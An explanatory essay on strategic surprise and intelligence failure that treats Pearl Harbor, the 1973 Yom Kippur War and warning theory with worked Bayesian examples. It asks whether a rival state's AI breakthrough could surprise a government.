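# Strategic surprise and the prospect of an unexpected AI breakthrough by a rival state

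## What is strategic surprise, and when does a new technology cause it?

Strategic surprise is an act or development by a rival that overturns a state's main planning assumptions, finds the state unprepared and forces a major response. The best-known cases are the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, and al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. A rival can also cause strategic surprise without attacking, by testing a bomb or launching a satellite before the state's planners thought it likely. Scholars took up the subject during the Cold War, when governments feared a nuclear strike without warning, and Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor became the founding work. More recently, two Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) releases, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, raise the question of whether a larger AI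 breakthrough could take a government by surprise.

### What the victim gets wrong, and who the victim is

Arnold's *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* quotes an influential definition by the political scientist Richard Betts, in which the victim "does not appreciate whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike". A government can be surprised if it is wrong about just one of these. It may doubt that an attack will come, expect it at a different time, guard the wrong border, or prepare for the wrong weapons. The definition also fits technology if we replace "strike" with "acquire a capability". In the late 1940s, American intelligence services knew that the Soviet Union was working towards an atomic bomb but misjudged when it would have one.

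Surprise comes in degrees. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, which few American officials had expected. Arnold points out that the surprise would have been bigger if the missiles had become operational before American intelligence found them, and much bigger still if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had revealed them publicly before Washington knew.

The same event can also surprise some groups and not others, because specialists, officials, investors and the public know different things. Most American analysts thought putting nuclear forces in Cuba was too risky for Moscow, but John McCone, the director of the CIA, did not. According to the CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, McCone noticed that the Soviets were building anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba and inferred that they meant to protect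 nuclear forces there. Writing that "the United States was surprised" leaves out who was. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, describe DeepSeek-R1 as a shock to American policymakers but not to most AI researchers. They call a surprise strategic only if it catches a decision maker who shapes policy on the matter. A fall in share prices is evidence of what investors had expected, but poor evidence of what a government had expected.

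### Intelligence failure and the two kinds of warning

An intelligence failure occurs when intelligence services' judgement turns out to be wrong, or when a correct judgement doesn't lead to action. Some scholars use the term only for wrong judgements. A writer for War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, found many case studies of intelligence failure but no commonly agreed definition.

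The attacks of 2001 show why the wider sense is useful. Davis (2003), a CIA veteran writing for the agency's centre for the study of analysis, concluded from the public record that the intelligence services had warned of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States, and that officials had received and believed the warning. They still did not take adequate protective measures. Betts, in *Surprise Attack*, had earlier attributed the success of surprise attacks more to political leaders' disbelief than to intelligence services' failure to warn. Davis's account is more troubling, because it suggests that officials may believe a warning and still balk at what acting on it would require.

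Strategic surprise and intelligence failure overlap, but they are not the same. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but after the invasion troops found no evidence of them. "Intelligence failure" describes this case better than "strategic surprise", the label Langan Riekhof and Lin give it, because Iraq had taken no unexpected action against anyone.

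Strategic warning is notice that a type of threat is growing, without its time or place, while tactical warning is notice that a specific event is about to happen. To adapt a comparison from Davis, a homeowner who hears that burglaries in the district are rising has strategic warning and can buy better locks; a call saying that a burglar is coming on Tuesday would be tactical warning. In February 2001 the CIA's director, George Tenet, gave strategic warning when he testified publicly that al-Qaeda was the most immediate and serious threat to the United States, without naming a date, target or method. Either kind of warning can be a false alarm, and officials who remember earlier false alarms are slower to act on the next warning.

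Davis counts a "menacing weapons breakthrough" among the incidents that tactical warning should detect, so the distinction between strategic and tactical warning already applies to more than attacks. For AI, strategic warning might be notice that a rival's laboratories are advancing faster than planners had assumed, while tactical warning might be notice that a named laboratory will have a particular capability by next month.

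Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, reviewed the literature for the US National Intelligence University and found contradictory definitions of these terms. Cynthia Grabo, a leading American warning analyst of the Cold War, reserved "strategic warning" for the judgement that an enemy has probably decided to use force. Other writers define the terms by how much time remains, or by whether the warning goes to a president or to a military commander. Proctor traces both terms to the Cold War task of detecting Soviet bombers and missiles, and would drop them. The distinction between broad and specific warning is still useful for technology, because it does not presuppose an attack.

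### Surprise without an attack

A technological surprise is a strategic surprise caused by a new capability, or by its timing, use or spread. Unlike a surprise attack, it may have no immediate victim and no hostile purpose. India attacked no one when it tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but the tests changed power relations in South Asia.

The victim of an attack also usually soon knows roughly what has happened and who did it, a benefit the CIA aid calls "strategic clarity". New technology provides much less of this clarity, and officials may take months to decide whether a development matters. In a 2017 memo for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, William Inboden argued that governments often fail to see how profound a surprise is when it first occurs. He gave a political example, the Tunisian protests of December 2010. They surprised the US government, but in his view they became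 a strategic surprise only in late January 2011, when the uprisings had spread to Egypt and put an American ally at risk.

Scholars disagree over whether a strategic surprise must be deliberate. One older usage reserved the term for cases in which a perpetrator set out to catch a target off guard. On that view, the Iranian revolution of 1979 was only an intelligence failure, because the revolutionaries wanted to depose the Shah, not to surprise the United States. Arnold objects that the consequences for the surprised government usually matter more than anyone's motives. The collapse of the Soviet Union, which nobody planned as a surprise, mattered to American strategy about as much as the attacks of 2001 did. Arnold also argues that deliberate and unintended surprises have the same causes, such as settled beliefs that filter out new evidence.

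The objection is convincing for technology. Engineers who find a cheaper way to train an AI system may be thinking only of their customers, but they can still upset a foreign government's plans. Arnold also includes events that no rival caused, such as the 2008 financial crisis. That may suit a general theory of surprise, but it is too broad for assessing what a competing state might do.

The CIA aid sorts cases differently, into sudden hostile action by a single actor, the abrupt breakdown of a complex system such as a state or an economy, and the slow transformation of a whole field. It lists the Soviet atomic test of 1949, Sputnik and the Indian tests under hostile action, and technological revolutions under slow transformation. AI could fit either of these two categories, because the surprise might be a single system that a rival unveils or a gradual change in industry and armed forces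 that nobody recognized the extent of in time.

### The Hoover framework

Langan Riekhof and Lin, in their May 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, set out a provisional framework for technological cases. They define a strategic technological surprise as a development in technology that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and thereby requires a major response. From historical cases they draw four criteria:

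- **Perpetrator.** A capability that alters power can be a strategic concern in a rival's hands even if the United States had it first.
- **Surprised party.** The surprise must reach policymakers. They may be unprepared despite warnings, because these came too early, described something that seemed improbable, or did not suit their agenda.
- **Disruption.** The effects must run deep and wide in at least one domain. Weapons of mass destruction are the clearest case, since their mere existence makes adversaries rethink plans and alliances.
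- **Response.** The event must warrant a major shift of resources, institutions or policy.

Two of these are hard to apply. The perpetrator fits awkwardly with technology, and Langan Riekhof and Lin themselves write that a technology may be so transformational that its impact matters more than the actors behind it. The response is a harder problem. They admit that if policymakers' reactions help to define the category, calling a surprise strategic is "a somewhat discretionary decision". A modest event could count as strategic because an alarmed government reorganised itself around it, and a grave event could fail to count because a complacent government did nothing.

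Arnold follows Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise in diplomacy, in asking whether an event has a considerable impact on the "real or expected division of power" among states. This test is useful because it at least directs attention to the world outside the government. It still requires judgement, as Arnold concedes, and because it includes the "expected" division of power, it still depends partly on perceptions.

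The other half of the framework follows a technology through its life, because a surprise can come at any stage.

Emergence is the rarest kind of surprise. Cold fusion would have been an example had it worked, because it would have overturned accepted physics and the economics of energy. But a real breakthrough can be hard to tell from error or hype when it is first discovered. The discovery of prions in 1982 contradicted the prevailing view that infection requires DNA or RNA, and only later forced changes in food and blood safety.

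An expected technology can still cause surprise by arriving early. The standard example is the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, although sources differ on how early it came. Langan Riekhof and Lin, like the CIA aid, say it came at least five years ahead of American estimates. Arnold cites estimates that gave mid-1953 as the most likely date, an error of about four years. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest that a quantum computer able to break current encryption would be a similar surprise if it arrived within the next couple of years.

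A technology's application can cause surprise when people use it in a way that nobody planned for. Manufacturers designed small quadcopter drones for photography and hobbyists, but soldiers in Ukraine used them to spot for artillery and drop grenades. Combining technologies can cause surprise just as inventing one can. In its advances of 1939 to 1941, the German army combined radios, tanks, aircraft and airborne troops, all of which already existed.

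Diffusion is how quickly and how widely a technology spreads. Electric light reached most American households almost 70 years after Edison's bulb, while Facebook grew from a network for college students into a global source of news in about a decade.

Some of a new technology's later effects are slow to appear, as when the printing press eventually upset power structures across Europe. Others depend on combining it with other technologies, as when the internet needed personal computers and smartphones before it could reach ordinary people.

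Langan Riekhof and Lin expect the emergence of new technologies to cause fewer surprises than their unplanned uses and long-run effects. They argue that academic papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early notice of most new technologies. This argument is weaker for research that a company or government keeps secret.

### The terms needed for AI

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data and stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters, or weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The lag is how far one country's best models trail another's, usually given in months. If Chinese developers match in July what American developers achieved in January, the lag is six months, though different tests can give different figures. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Compute is the computing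 power that developers use to train or run models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, in order to limit China's compute. It has revised the rules several times. A government that relies on these controls to preserve its lead is making a planning assumption that a rival can overturn. If the rival turned out to be less far behind than expected, that would be a surprise of timing, and the release of an open-weight model can turn it into a surprise of diffusion within days.

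### Five questions for judging a case

Whether an event was a strategic surprise depends on expectation, power and response. Signals and intent help to explain how it came about. We can apply these factors to the Soviet atomic test of 1949.

1. **Did decision makers expect otherwise?** The evidence should date from before the event and concern people who made policy. In 1949 President Truman's defence secretary, Louis Johnson, and national security adviser, Sidney Souers, had both received the estimates pointing to 1953. Both at first refused to believe that the test had happened, and Souers hoped that a Soviet reactor had had an accident.

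2. **Were signals available?** A signal is a piece of information that truly points to the coming event. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known, makes this question easy to answer wrongly. American analysts in 1949 had enough evidence to expect a Soviet bomb eventually. They misjudged the pace of a programme that espionage inside the American bomb project had helped to speed up.

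3. **Did the balance of power change?** Both the real and the expected division of power count, but they may move by different amounts. The test ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, a real change, even though the Soviet Union did not yet have an arsenal to match.

4. **Was a major response needed?** What the event required and what the government did are separate matters, and a large reaction does not prove a large cause. The Soviet bomb was one of several influences that pushed the United States towards thermonuclear weapons.

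5. **Was surprise intended?** A surprise can be strategic without being deliberate, but intent affects the chances of warning, because a rival that hides its work leaves fewer traces than one that publishes it. The Soviet Union built its bomb in secret and left it to Truman to announce the test.

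## Why did the warnings before Pearl Harbor fail?

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers took the US Pacific Fleet by surprise in an attack on its base in Hawaii. American codebreakers had by then been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. According to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, early writers on warning blamed such surprises on a lack of information. Roberta Wohlstetter argued instead that American officials had the information but failed to pick it out. Her critics answered that the information that mattered never reached those officials.

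### What officials had before the attack

The Army and Navy showed the decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, code-named Magic, to very few people, because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned that Americans were reading them. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study by the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, that drew on the congressional investigation of the attack, reports that the heads of Army and Navy intelligence and the State Department had access to Magic, but the general who ran the intelligence branch within Army intelligence did not. The FBI, which was responsible for catching spies, never learned of a message from Tokyo telling Japanese agents in the United States what to look for. The two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel of the Pacific Fleet and General Walter Short of the Army, did not receive the messages either, although the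 Navy sometimes sent Kimmel the gist. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, and Admiral Richmond Turner, the Navy's head of war plans, both thought Kimmel was getting Magic, and neither checked in more than six months.

One group of messages later became notorious. On 24 September 1941 Japan's foreign minister, Toyoda, asked the consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report on the warships and carriers there, mentioning if possible when two or more lay alongside the same wharf. The US Army translated this on 9 October. A follow-up asked for reports at least twice a week and for extra secrecy; the Americans translated it on 3 December. No senior officer in Washington saw any special significance in the requests, and nobody passed them to Kimmel or Short. Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships and defences in Panama, Manila and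 the American west coast, and Japan had a reputation for collecting every scrap of information. The congressional committee decided that the messages showed a particular interest in the fleet's base and should have gone to Hawaii, though they did not amount to a plan for bombing the harbour.

Washington expected war. On 27 November Stark sent Kimmel and the commander of the Asiatic Fleet a dispatch that began "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning". He wrote that he expected Japan to make an aggressive move within days. He thought the evidence pointed to a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (the neck of land between Thailand and Malaya) or possibly Borneo, but he did not mention Hawaii.

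The officers who prepared the dispatch later gave Navy investigators different reasons for leaving out Hawaii, according to the Hewitt Inquiry's *The War Warning of November 27th*. Stark said he had listed the places where his best intelligence suggested Japan would attack, and that he and his advisers did not generally expect a raid on Hawaii. His deputy, Admiral Royal Ingersoll, said they had no information of an aggressive movement in any other direction. Turner claimed he had expected some kind of attack on Hawaii but left it out because he did not think the Japanese would land troops there. He was testifying after the event, and it is hard to see why someone who expected a raid on the fleet would not have told its commander.

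Stark also ordered Kimmel to "execute an appropriate defensive deployment". He and Turner meant this to include long-range reconnaissance and a high state of readiness. Admiral Charles McMorris, who had been on Kimmel's staff, testified that the fleet's disposition did not materially change, apart from some movements to the outlying islands of Midway and Wake. Washington did not ask Kimmel what he had done. In Hawaii, each commander assumed the other was on guard. Short thought the Navy was flying distant patrols, and Kimmel thought the Army would put its radar, fighters and anti-aircraft guns on alert.

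The commanders in Hawaii had thought of a surprise raid and planned for it on paper, but they did not believe one was about to happen. Kimmel had written to Stark in February that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was possible. In March the two air commanders in Hawaii had drawn up an estimate that described such an attack and ranked air attack as the main threat to Hawaii. In *Critical Period*, the Army's board of inquiry contrasted that estimate with Kimmel's testimony that no intelligence had given reason to expect an air attack.

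In the first days of December the Americans learned that Japanese embassies and consulates were destroying their codes. Almost all the witnesses before Congress called this the most significant sign of imminent war between 27 November and 6 December. Kimmel heard of it four times, did not think it vital and did not tell Short. Short testified that the news would have affected him more than anything else, though there is evidence that his own staff had told him. The Japanese navy also changed its radio call signs on 1 December, one month after the previous change instead of the usual six. The next day Kimmel's intelligence officer reported that he had no reliable information on four of Japan's carriers. Kimmel accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters.

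On the evening of 6 December an intelligence officer brought Short the transcript of a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked a Honolulu resident named Mori about aircraft flights, searchlights and ships. Short and his intelligence chief thought the officer was perhaps "too intelligence conscious". Kimmel did not see the transcript until after the attack. The next morning, codebreakers in Washington read an instruction to deliver Japan's final diplomatic note at one o'clock, which was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, tried to warn all the Pacific outposts as soon as he saw it. But the Army could not reach Hawaii by radio, so his warning went by commercial telegraph and arrived too late.

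Officers in Hawaii discounted two signals of the attack. A destroyer reported attacking a submarine close to the harbour. According to evidence before the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district, considered that this might be the start of an attack but dismissed the idea because there had been several similar reports recently. Then an Army radar station picked up a large group of aircraft about 130 miles from the island. The operators telephoned the duty officer, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. After the raid the same station tracked the Japanese aircraft flying back north towards their carriers. Kimmel said this information took two days to reach him.

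### Wohlstetter's argument

Wohlstetter (1962) used the published record of the investigations to argue in *Pearl Harbor* that the failure lay in interpretation. She first argued that signals existed. Magic gave Washington a close view of Japanese diplomacy, and officials correctly concluded that negotiations had failed and that war was near.

Second, noise hid the true signals, which arrived among many pieces of information that pointed elsewhere. According to the History News Network's summary of the book, other intelligence suggested that Japan might attack Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard. Much of this noise was accurate. Japanese troops were moving south, and Casey, the Australian minister in Washington, cabled home the US Army's opinion that the first move would be against Thailand. Secrecy and rivalry made matters worse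 by dividing the signals among people who could not compare them.

Third, officials judged the evidence by what they already believed. Many found it hard to accept that Japan would start a war with the United States that it had no hope of winning. Wirtz, in *Theory of Surprise*, explains this difficulty with Michael Handel's paradox that the riskier a plan is, the less the victim expects it and the better it may work. A weaker state has the most reason to gamble on surprise, because surprise lets it attempt things it could not do against an alert opponent. The stronger state sees that such a gamble would fail against an alert opponent and dismisses it as reckless. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling similarly warned against treating the unfamiliar as improbable.

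In October, the request about ships in the harbour was one of many requests about many ports. Its purpose became obvious only after the attack. Wohlstetter concluded that a reader who knows the outcome will always overestimate how clear the signals were, and that better organisation or more intelligence collection would not guarantee warning next time.

### The case that the decisive signals were missing

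Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises*, objected that Wohlstetter used the word "signal" too broadly. A message showing that Japan was about to go to war is a signal of war, but not of an attack on Pearl Harbor. On this view, the Americans were surprised because they had collected very little that pointed to Pearl Harbor. David Kahn (1991), a historian of codebreaking, likewise blamed collection more than analysis in *The intelligence failure of Pearl Harbor*. Reading diplomatic messages could not have revealed the plan, because Tokyo had not told its diplomats about it.

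Levite tested the claim by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. The enemy was the same, and so were many of the American intelligence officers. But this time the Americans could read enough of Japan's naval code to tell Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, where the Japanese fleet would strike and roughly when. Nimitz had his carriers waiting, and they sank four Japanese carriers. Levite reasoned that if preconceptions and bureaucracy had been the main cause of failure in 1941, they should have caused trouble again six months later, but good information had overcome them.

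The Japanese naval messages that American stations intercepted before Pearl Harbor are the most important evidence on why the warnings failed. To encode a message in Japan's main naval code, which the Americans called JN-25, a clerk looked up each word or phrase in a code book of some 30,000 five-digit groups, then disguised each group by adding digits from a book of random numbers. Codebreakers had to strip off the added digits and then work out what each group meant. Hanyok (2008), in *Catching the Fox Unaware*, reports that by December 1941 they could strip off the digits but had recovered only about 10% of the meanings, mostly numbers and stock phrases. He compares this to reading a foreign text with a dictionary that defines a random tenth of the words.

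American codebreakers read the intercepted Japanese messages only in 1945 and 1946. Frederick Parker, a historian at the US National Security Agency, found in *A New View of Pearl Harbor* that some concerned exercises in which carrier aircraft launched specially modified torpedoes, including a drill against large warships at anchor. Others concerned extra tankers, fuel stored on carriers' decks and practice in refuelling at sea, which suggested a distant target. Others showed that part of the force was at a remote bay in the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Navy office that supplied evidence to Congress did not receive these translations, even though the codebreakers produced them during the congressional inquiry. Wohlstetter also did not have the translations when she wrote her account.

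This supports Levite and Kahn, but less than it first appears. The National Cryptologic Foundation states that 188 of these messages, taken together, would clearly have indicated Japanese intentions. But American stations had intercepted thousands of naval messages. Even with the code broken, an analyst in November 1941 would have had to separate signals from noise without knowing which 188 to put together. Parker himself calls the evidence for the strike force's movements suggestive, not definitive.

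Parker and Hanyok disagree over why the Americans lost track of the Japanese carriers. Parker blames a shortage of codebreakers and linguists, most of whom the Navy had assigned to diplomatic messages. Hanyok attributes it mainly to Japanese deception. The carriers' crews disabled their transmitters before crossing the Pacific, while their regular radio operators stayed in Japan and sent false messages under the ships' old call signs. American listeners recognised each operator's style of tapping out Morse code, took bearings on the transmissions and concluded that the carriers were still in Japanese waters. Kimmel's command received a report during the attack from a station in the Philippines that placed the carrier *Akagi* south of the Japanese island of Kyushu.

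These accounts are compatible, and Hanyok's evidence supports both. The Americans had no good signal of where the carriers were, and their officers were too ready to accept false ones. The deception worked because the Americans could not read the messages and had to rely on call signs and bearings. It also worked because it confirmed what they believed. For years Japan's navy had practised holding its main force in home waters until the Americans came. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had abandoned that strategy in 1941, but American intelligence had missed the change.

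In *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy*, Betts (1989) defended Wohlstetter against the comparison with Midway by pointing out that the United States was already at war by June 1942. Nimitz did not have to decide whether Japan would dare to attack or worry that his precautions would provoke an attack. Ingersoll, by contrast, testified that he and his colleagues had wanted to warn the fleet in November 1941 without taking any step that might start a war. Wirtz adds that a carrier raid near Hawaii was no longer a new idea by the time of Midway. The Americans had better information by then and were also more willing to believe it, so Midway cannot show which change mattered more. The political scientist Erik Dahl credits both, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

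Wirtz also argues that accurate evidence nearly always turns up somewhere in the files after a surprise, but that the victim lacked the context to understand it. The events of the last morning fit this argument well. The submarine and the radar contact were real signals that pointed specifically to Hawaii, and the right organisations had them before the first bomb fell. An alert then could not have stopped the raid, but it could have put crews at their guns and fighters in the air.

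The dispute is easier to settle if whether, when and where Japan would attack are treated as separate questions. Washington correctly judged that war would come within days. The failure on the first two questions was that Kimmel and Short did too little with the warning they received. On where the attack would fall, Levite and Kahn have the better case, at least until the final hours. The request for ship positions and the Mori call were thin evidence compared with the visible movement of fleets and troops towards south-east Asia. Japan also attacked the Philippines and Malaya, so the officers who expected an attack there were right, but their estimate was incomplete.

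### How much a warning sign is worth

"Signal" and "noise" are also terms in signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for problems such as reading a radar screen. An operator watching for aircraft can err by missing a real one or by reporting one that isn't there. The hit rate is the share of real events that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful periods in which an alarm sounds. A detector that sounds constantly has a perfect hit rate but is useless, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

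How common attacks are matters just as much as how often an indicator appears on attack days and on ordinary days. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000, and that an indicator, such as a burst of unusual radio traffic, appears on 80% of attack days and 5% of ordinary days. In 100,000 days there would be 100 attack days, and the indicator would appear on 80 of them. It would also appear on 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary days. When an analyst sees the indicator, the chance of an attack that day is therefore 80 in 5,075, or about 1.6%, and there are about 62 false alarms for every true one.

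Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

P(attack, given the indicator) = (0.8 × 0.001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.016

Working in odds is often easier. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, here 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 999 by 16 gives 16 to 999, or about 1 to 62. An attack is nearly sixteen times more likely once the indicator appears, but still very unlikely.

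The likelihood ratio also makes Levite's objection to Wohlstetter more precise. Japan would have burned its codes before attacking any American territory, so the code burning greatly raised the odds of war but hardly changed the odds of a raid on Hawaii relative to one on the Philippines. A torpedo drill against anchored warships would have had a much higher likelihood ratio for an attack on a harbour.

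Analysts can reduce false alarms by raising their threshold, the strength of evidence they require before giving a warning, but they then miss more attacks. The middle row of the table is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for a lower and a higher threshold. The chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 in all three rows.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of attack after an alarm | False alarms per true alarm |
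|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 0.5% | 210 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 1.6% | 62 |
| High | 50% | 1% | 4.8% | 20 |

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At a 1.6% chance of attack, precautions are worth taking if the harm they would prevent in a real attack is more than about 62 times the harm done by taking them needlessly. Manning the anti-aircraft guns for a morning might pass that test, while mobilising an army probably would not. Waiting for better evidence also has a downside. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies this kind of reasoning to Pearl Harbor and treats the analyst's problem as a choice between alerting a decision maker now and waiting to learn more.

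The strongest criticism of how Bloch read the submarine report is that the starting odds had changed. In an ordinary month, earlier false contacts were a sensible reason to doubt a new one. But after a war warning and the burning of codes, an attack on any given day was more likely than usual. If the chance had risen to 1 in 20, the same indicator, with a likelihood ratio of 16, would have raised it to about 46%. Even a strategic warning that is too vague to act on by itself can be a good reason to take the next tactical warning far more seriously.

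If a second indicator also appears, and is as good as the first and independent of it, the odds of attack increase by another factor of 16, from 16:999 to 256:999. The chance of attack rises from 1.6% to about 20%, with roughly four false alarms for each true one. However, both indicators appear on only 64% of attack days, so a commander who waits for both will miss more than a third of attacks. Acting on either one would catch 96% of attacks, but with about 101 false alarms for each true one.

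Two indicators are independent here if, on attack days and on ordinary days alike, seeing one does not make the other more or less likely. Reports that repeat the same source are not independent, and if the second only copies the first, the chance of attack stays at 1.6%. The same rule applies to reassuring reports. In the last days before the attack, intelligence officers in Hawaii, the Philippines and Washington all placed most of Japan's carriers in home waters. Their agreement was weak confirmation because all three groups relied almost entirely on the same radio traffic, some of which the Japanese navy had faked to deceive listeners.

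## Why did Israel misread the preparations for war in 1973?

On 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Israel recovered and ended the war with its guns in range of Damascus. But the Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph (2009) estimates in *Israel Studies An Anthology: The 1973 Yom Kippur War* that about 600 Israeli soldiers died in the first thirty hours, and he attributes these losses mainly to the intelligence failure.

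According to *Enigma*, an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, Israel knew the Egyptian army's structure, weapons and plan of attack, and had a spy close to President Anwar Sadat. A shortage of information, which Levite and Kahn blamed for Pearl Harbor, therefore does not explain this surprise. A day before the attack, Aman, Israel's military intelligence branch, still called the likelihood of war "low". The army depended on Aman's warning because reservists made up about 80% of its ground forces and needed at least 48 hours to mobilise. The warning came only ten hours before the attack.

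### The conception

The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, blamed Aman's "obdurate adherence" to what Israelis called the conception, the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Aman also thought Egypt needed surface-to-surface missiles to deter Israel from bombing targets far behind the front.

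Under what became known as "the conception", Israeli intelligence inferred Egypt's intentions from its capabilities. It reasoned that Egypt could not retake the Sinai Peninsula, which it had lost to Israel in 1967, while Israel controlled the air. It assumed that Sadat knew this and would not start a war he expected to lose. It therefore expected no war until Egypt received the aircraft and missiles it needed.

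The evidence for this was good. Much of it came from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's previous president and an aide to Sadat, who had volunteered to spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. According to Brookings, Marwan handed over scores of secret documents and reported that Sadat himself was convinced he needed long-range fighter-bombers and Scud missiles before going to war. For a time, the conception accurately described Egyptian thinking.

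In October 1972 Sadat changed his mind and, Bar-Joseph writes, ordered his army to prepare to seize a strip of Sinai only about 10 kilometres deep, which anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side of the canal could protect. Sadat hoped that a limited war would make the superpowers press Israel to negotiate over the rest of Sinai. He did not need bombers that could reach Israeli airfields for this plan.

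Aman's reasoning had depended on an unstated assumption that Egypt would fight only to win back its land by force. According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty*, Israelis thought of victory in purely military terms, while Sadat would accept losses on the battlefield to win at the negotiating table. This is an example of mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons and chooses as one would oneself. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, later claimed to have passed on news of the new strategy, but General Eli Zeira, Aman's director, denied it.

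Aman's picture of Egyptian strength also went out of date. Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, explains that Israel relied on evidence that Egypt's generals thought their army too weak. They did think so in 1971 and 1972, but large Soviet arms deliveries in 1973 made them more confident. Aman reported the new weapons without changing its view of what Egypt could do with them. Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI could likewise be right when analysts form them and wrong a year later.

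### The alert of spring 1973

In April 1973 Marwan sent the Mossad a code word meaning that war was imminent, and other reports said that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Zeira doubted these warnings, but the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the army's chief of staff, General David Elazar, prepared the army for war in a redeployment code-named Blue-White. In May Egypt held a large exercise but did not attack.

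The money and effort spent on the alert now looked wasted, and Zeira looked right. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that secret listening devices inside Egypt had shown that the May exercise was only a drill, which led senior officers to conclude that the devices would give them at least 48 hours' warning of a real war. The episode also strengthened a belief that fear of the Israeli army was holding Egypt and Syria back, but according to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir*, the two countries had intended to attack and the Soviet Union had dissuaded them.

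Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to each new warning after earlier ones have come to nothing. This is partly reasonable, because a false alarm is evidence that an indicator is unreliable. But the warnings of April 1973 had correctly reported a plan that Egypt then postponed. Israeli officials could not tell a postponed attack from one that had never been planned, so they trusted their best sources less even though the reports had been accurate. Many of the Egyptian artillery units and much of the bridging equipment also stayed near the canal after the exercise, which left Egypt less to move in the autumn.

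### How the evidence of the last two weeks came to fit

Egypt hid its final preparations inside another exercise, Tahrir 41, which could explain most of what an observer would detect, such as convoys, radio traffic and troops at the front. The Jewish Virtual Library states that only Sadat and his war minister knew of the war plans before October. An Israeli listening to an Egyptian battalion commander would therefore have heard someone who believed he was taking part in an exercise. Some Egyptian soldiers also had orders to swim, fish and eat oranges where the Israelis could see them.

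A build-up of troops is about as likely before an exercise as before an attack, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The useful evidence was of preparations that an exercise did not require, and there was plenty of it. Ben-Zvi reports that by 29 September Aman had noticed the largest stockpiling of ammunition yet. By 1 October observation posts were reporting that Egyptian engineers were clearing minefields and bringing up pontoon bridges. Zeira interpreted all this as part of the exercise, which was due to end on 7 October.

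Syria had increased the number of anti-aircraft missile batteries covering the Golan from one in January to 31, and most of its army was near the front. Aman took this for a defensive deployment.

Aman's leaders also dismissed warnings from human sources. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would join in. He gave no date, so this was a strategic warning. Brookings recounts that Zeira and his head of research, General Aryeh Shalev, dismissed it as vague and probably guesswork. When Lieutenant Colonel Zussia Keniezer, an Aman expert on Jordan, told Shalev that the king was warning of war with both countries, Shalev called him an alarmist.

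On the night of 4 October, Soviet aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet advisers from Egypt and Syria. This troubled Zeira, who had no ready explanation. In minutes quoted by Ynet, he suggested that the Soviets might fear that Israel would attack, fear that Egypt and Syria would attack, or have quarrelled with the two countries. The second explanation meant that war was coming, yet he went on to say that the likelihood of war was "low and even lower than low".

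American agreement gave the Israelis false comfort because, as with the reports on Japan's carriers in 1941, the second opinion mostly repeated the first. Bar-Joseph notes that the CIA relied mostly on Israeli estimates of the likelihood of war. Bar (2025), a former Israeli intelligence officer, adds in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* that American intelligence accepted the explanation that the preparations were an exercise and passed it back to Israel, which treated it as confirmation.

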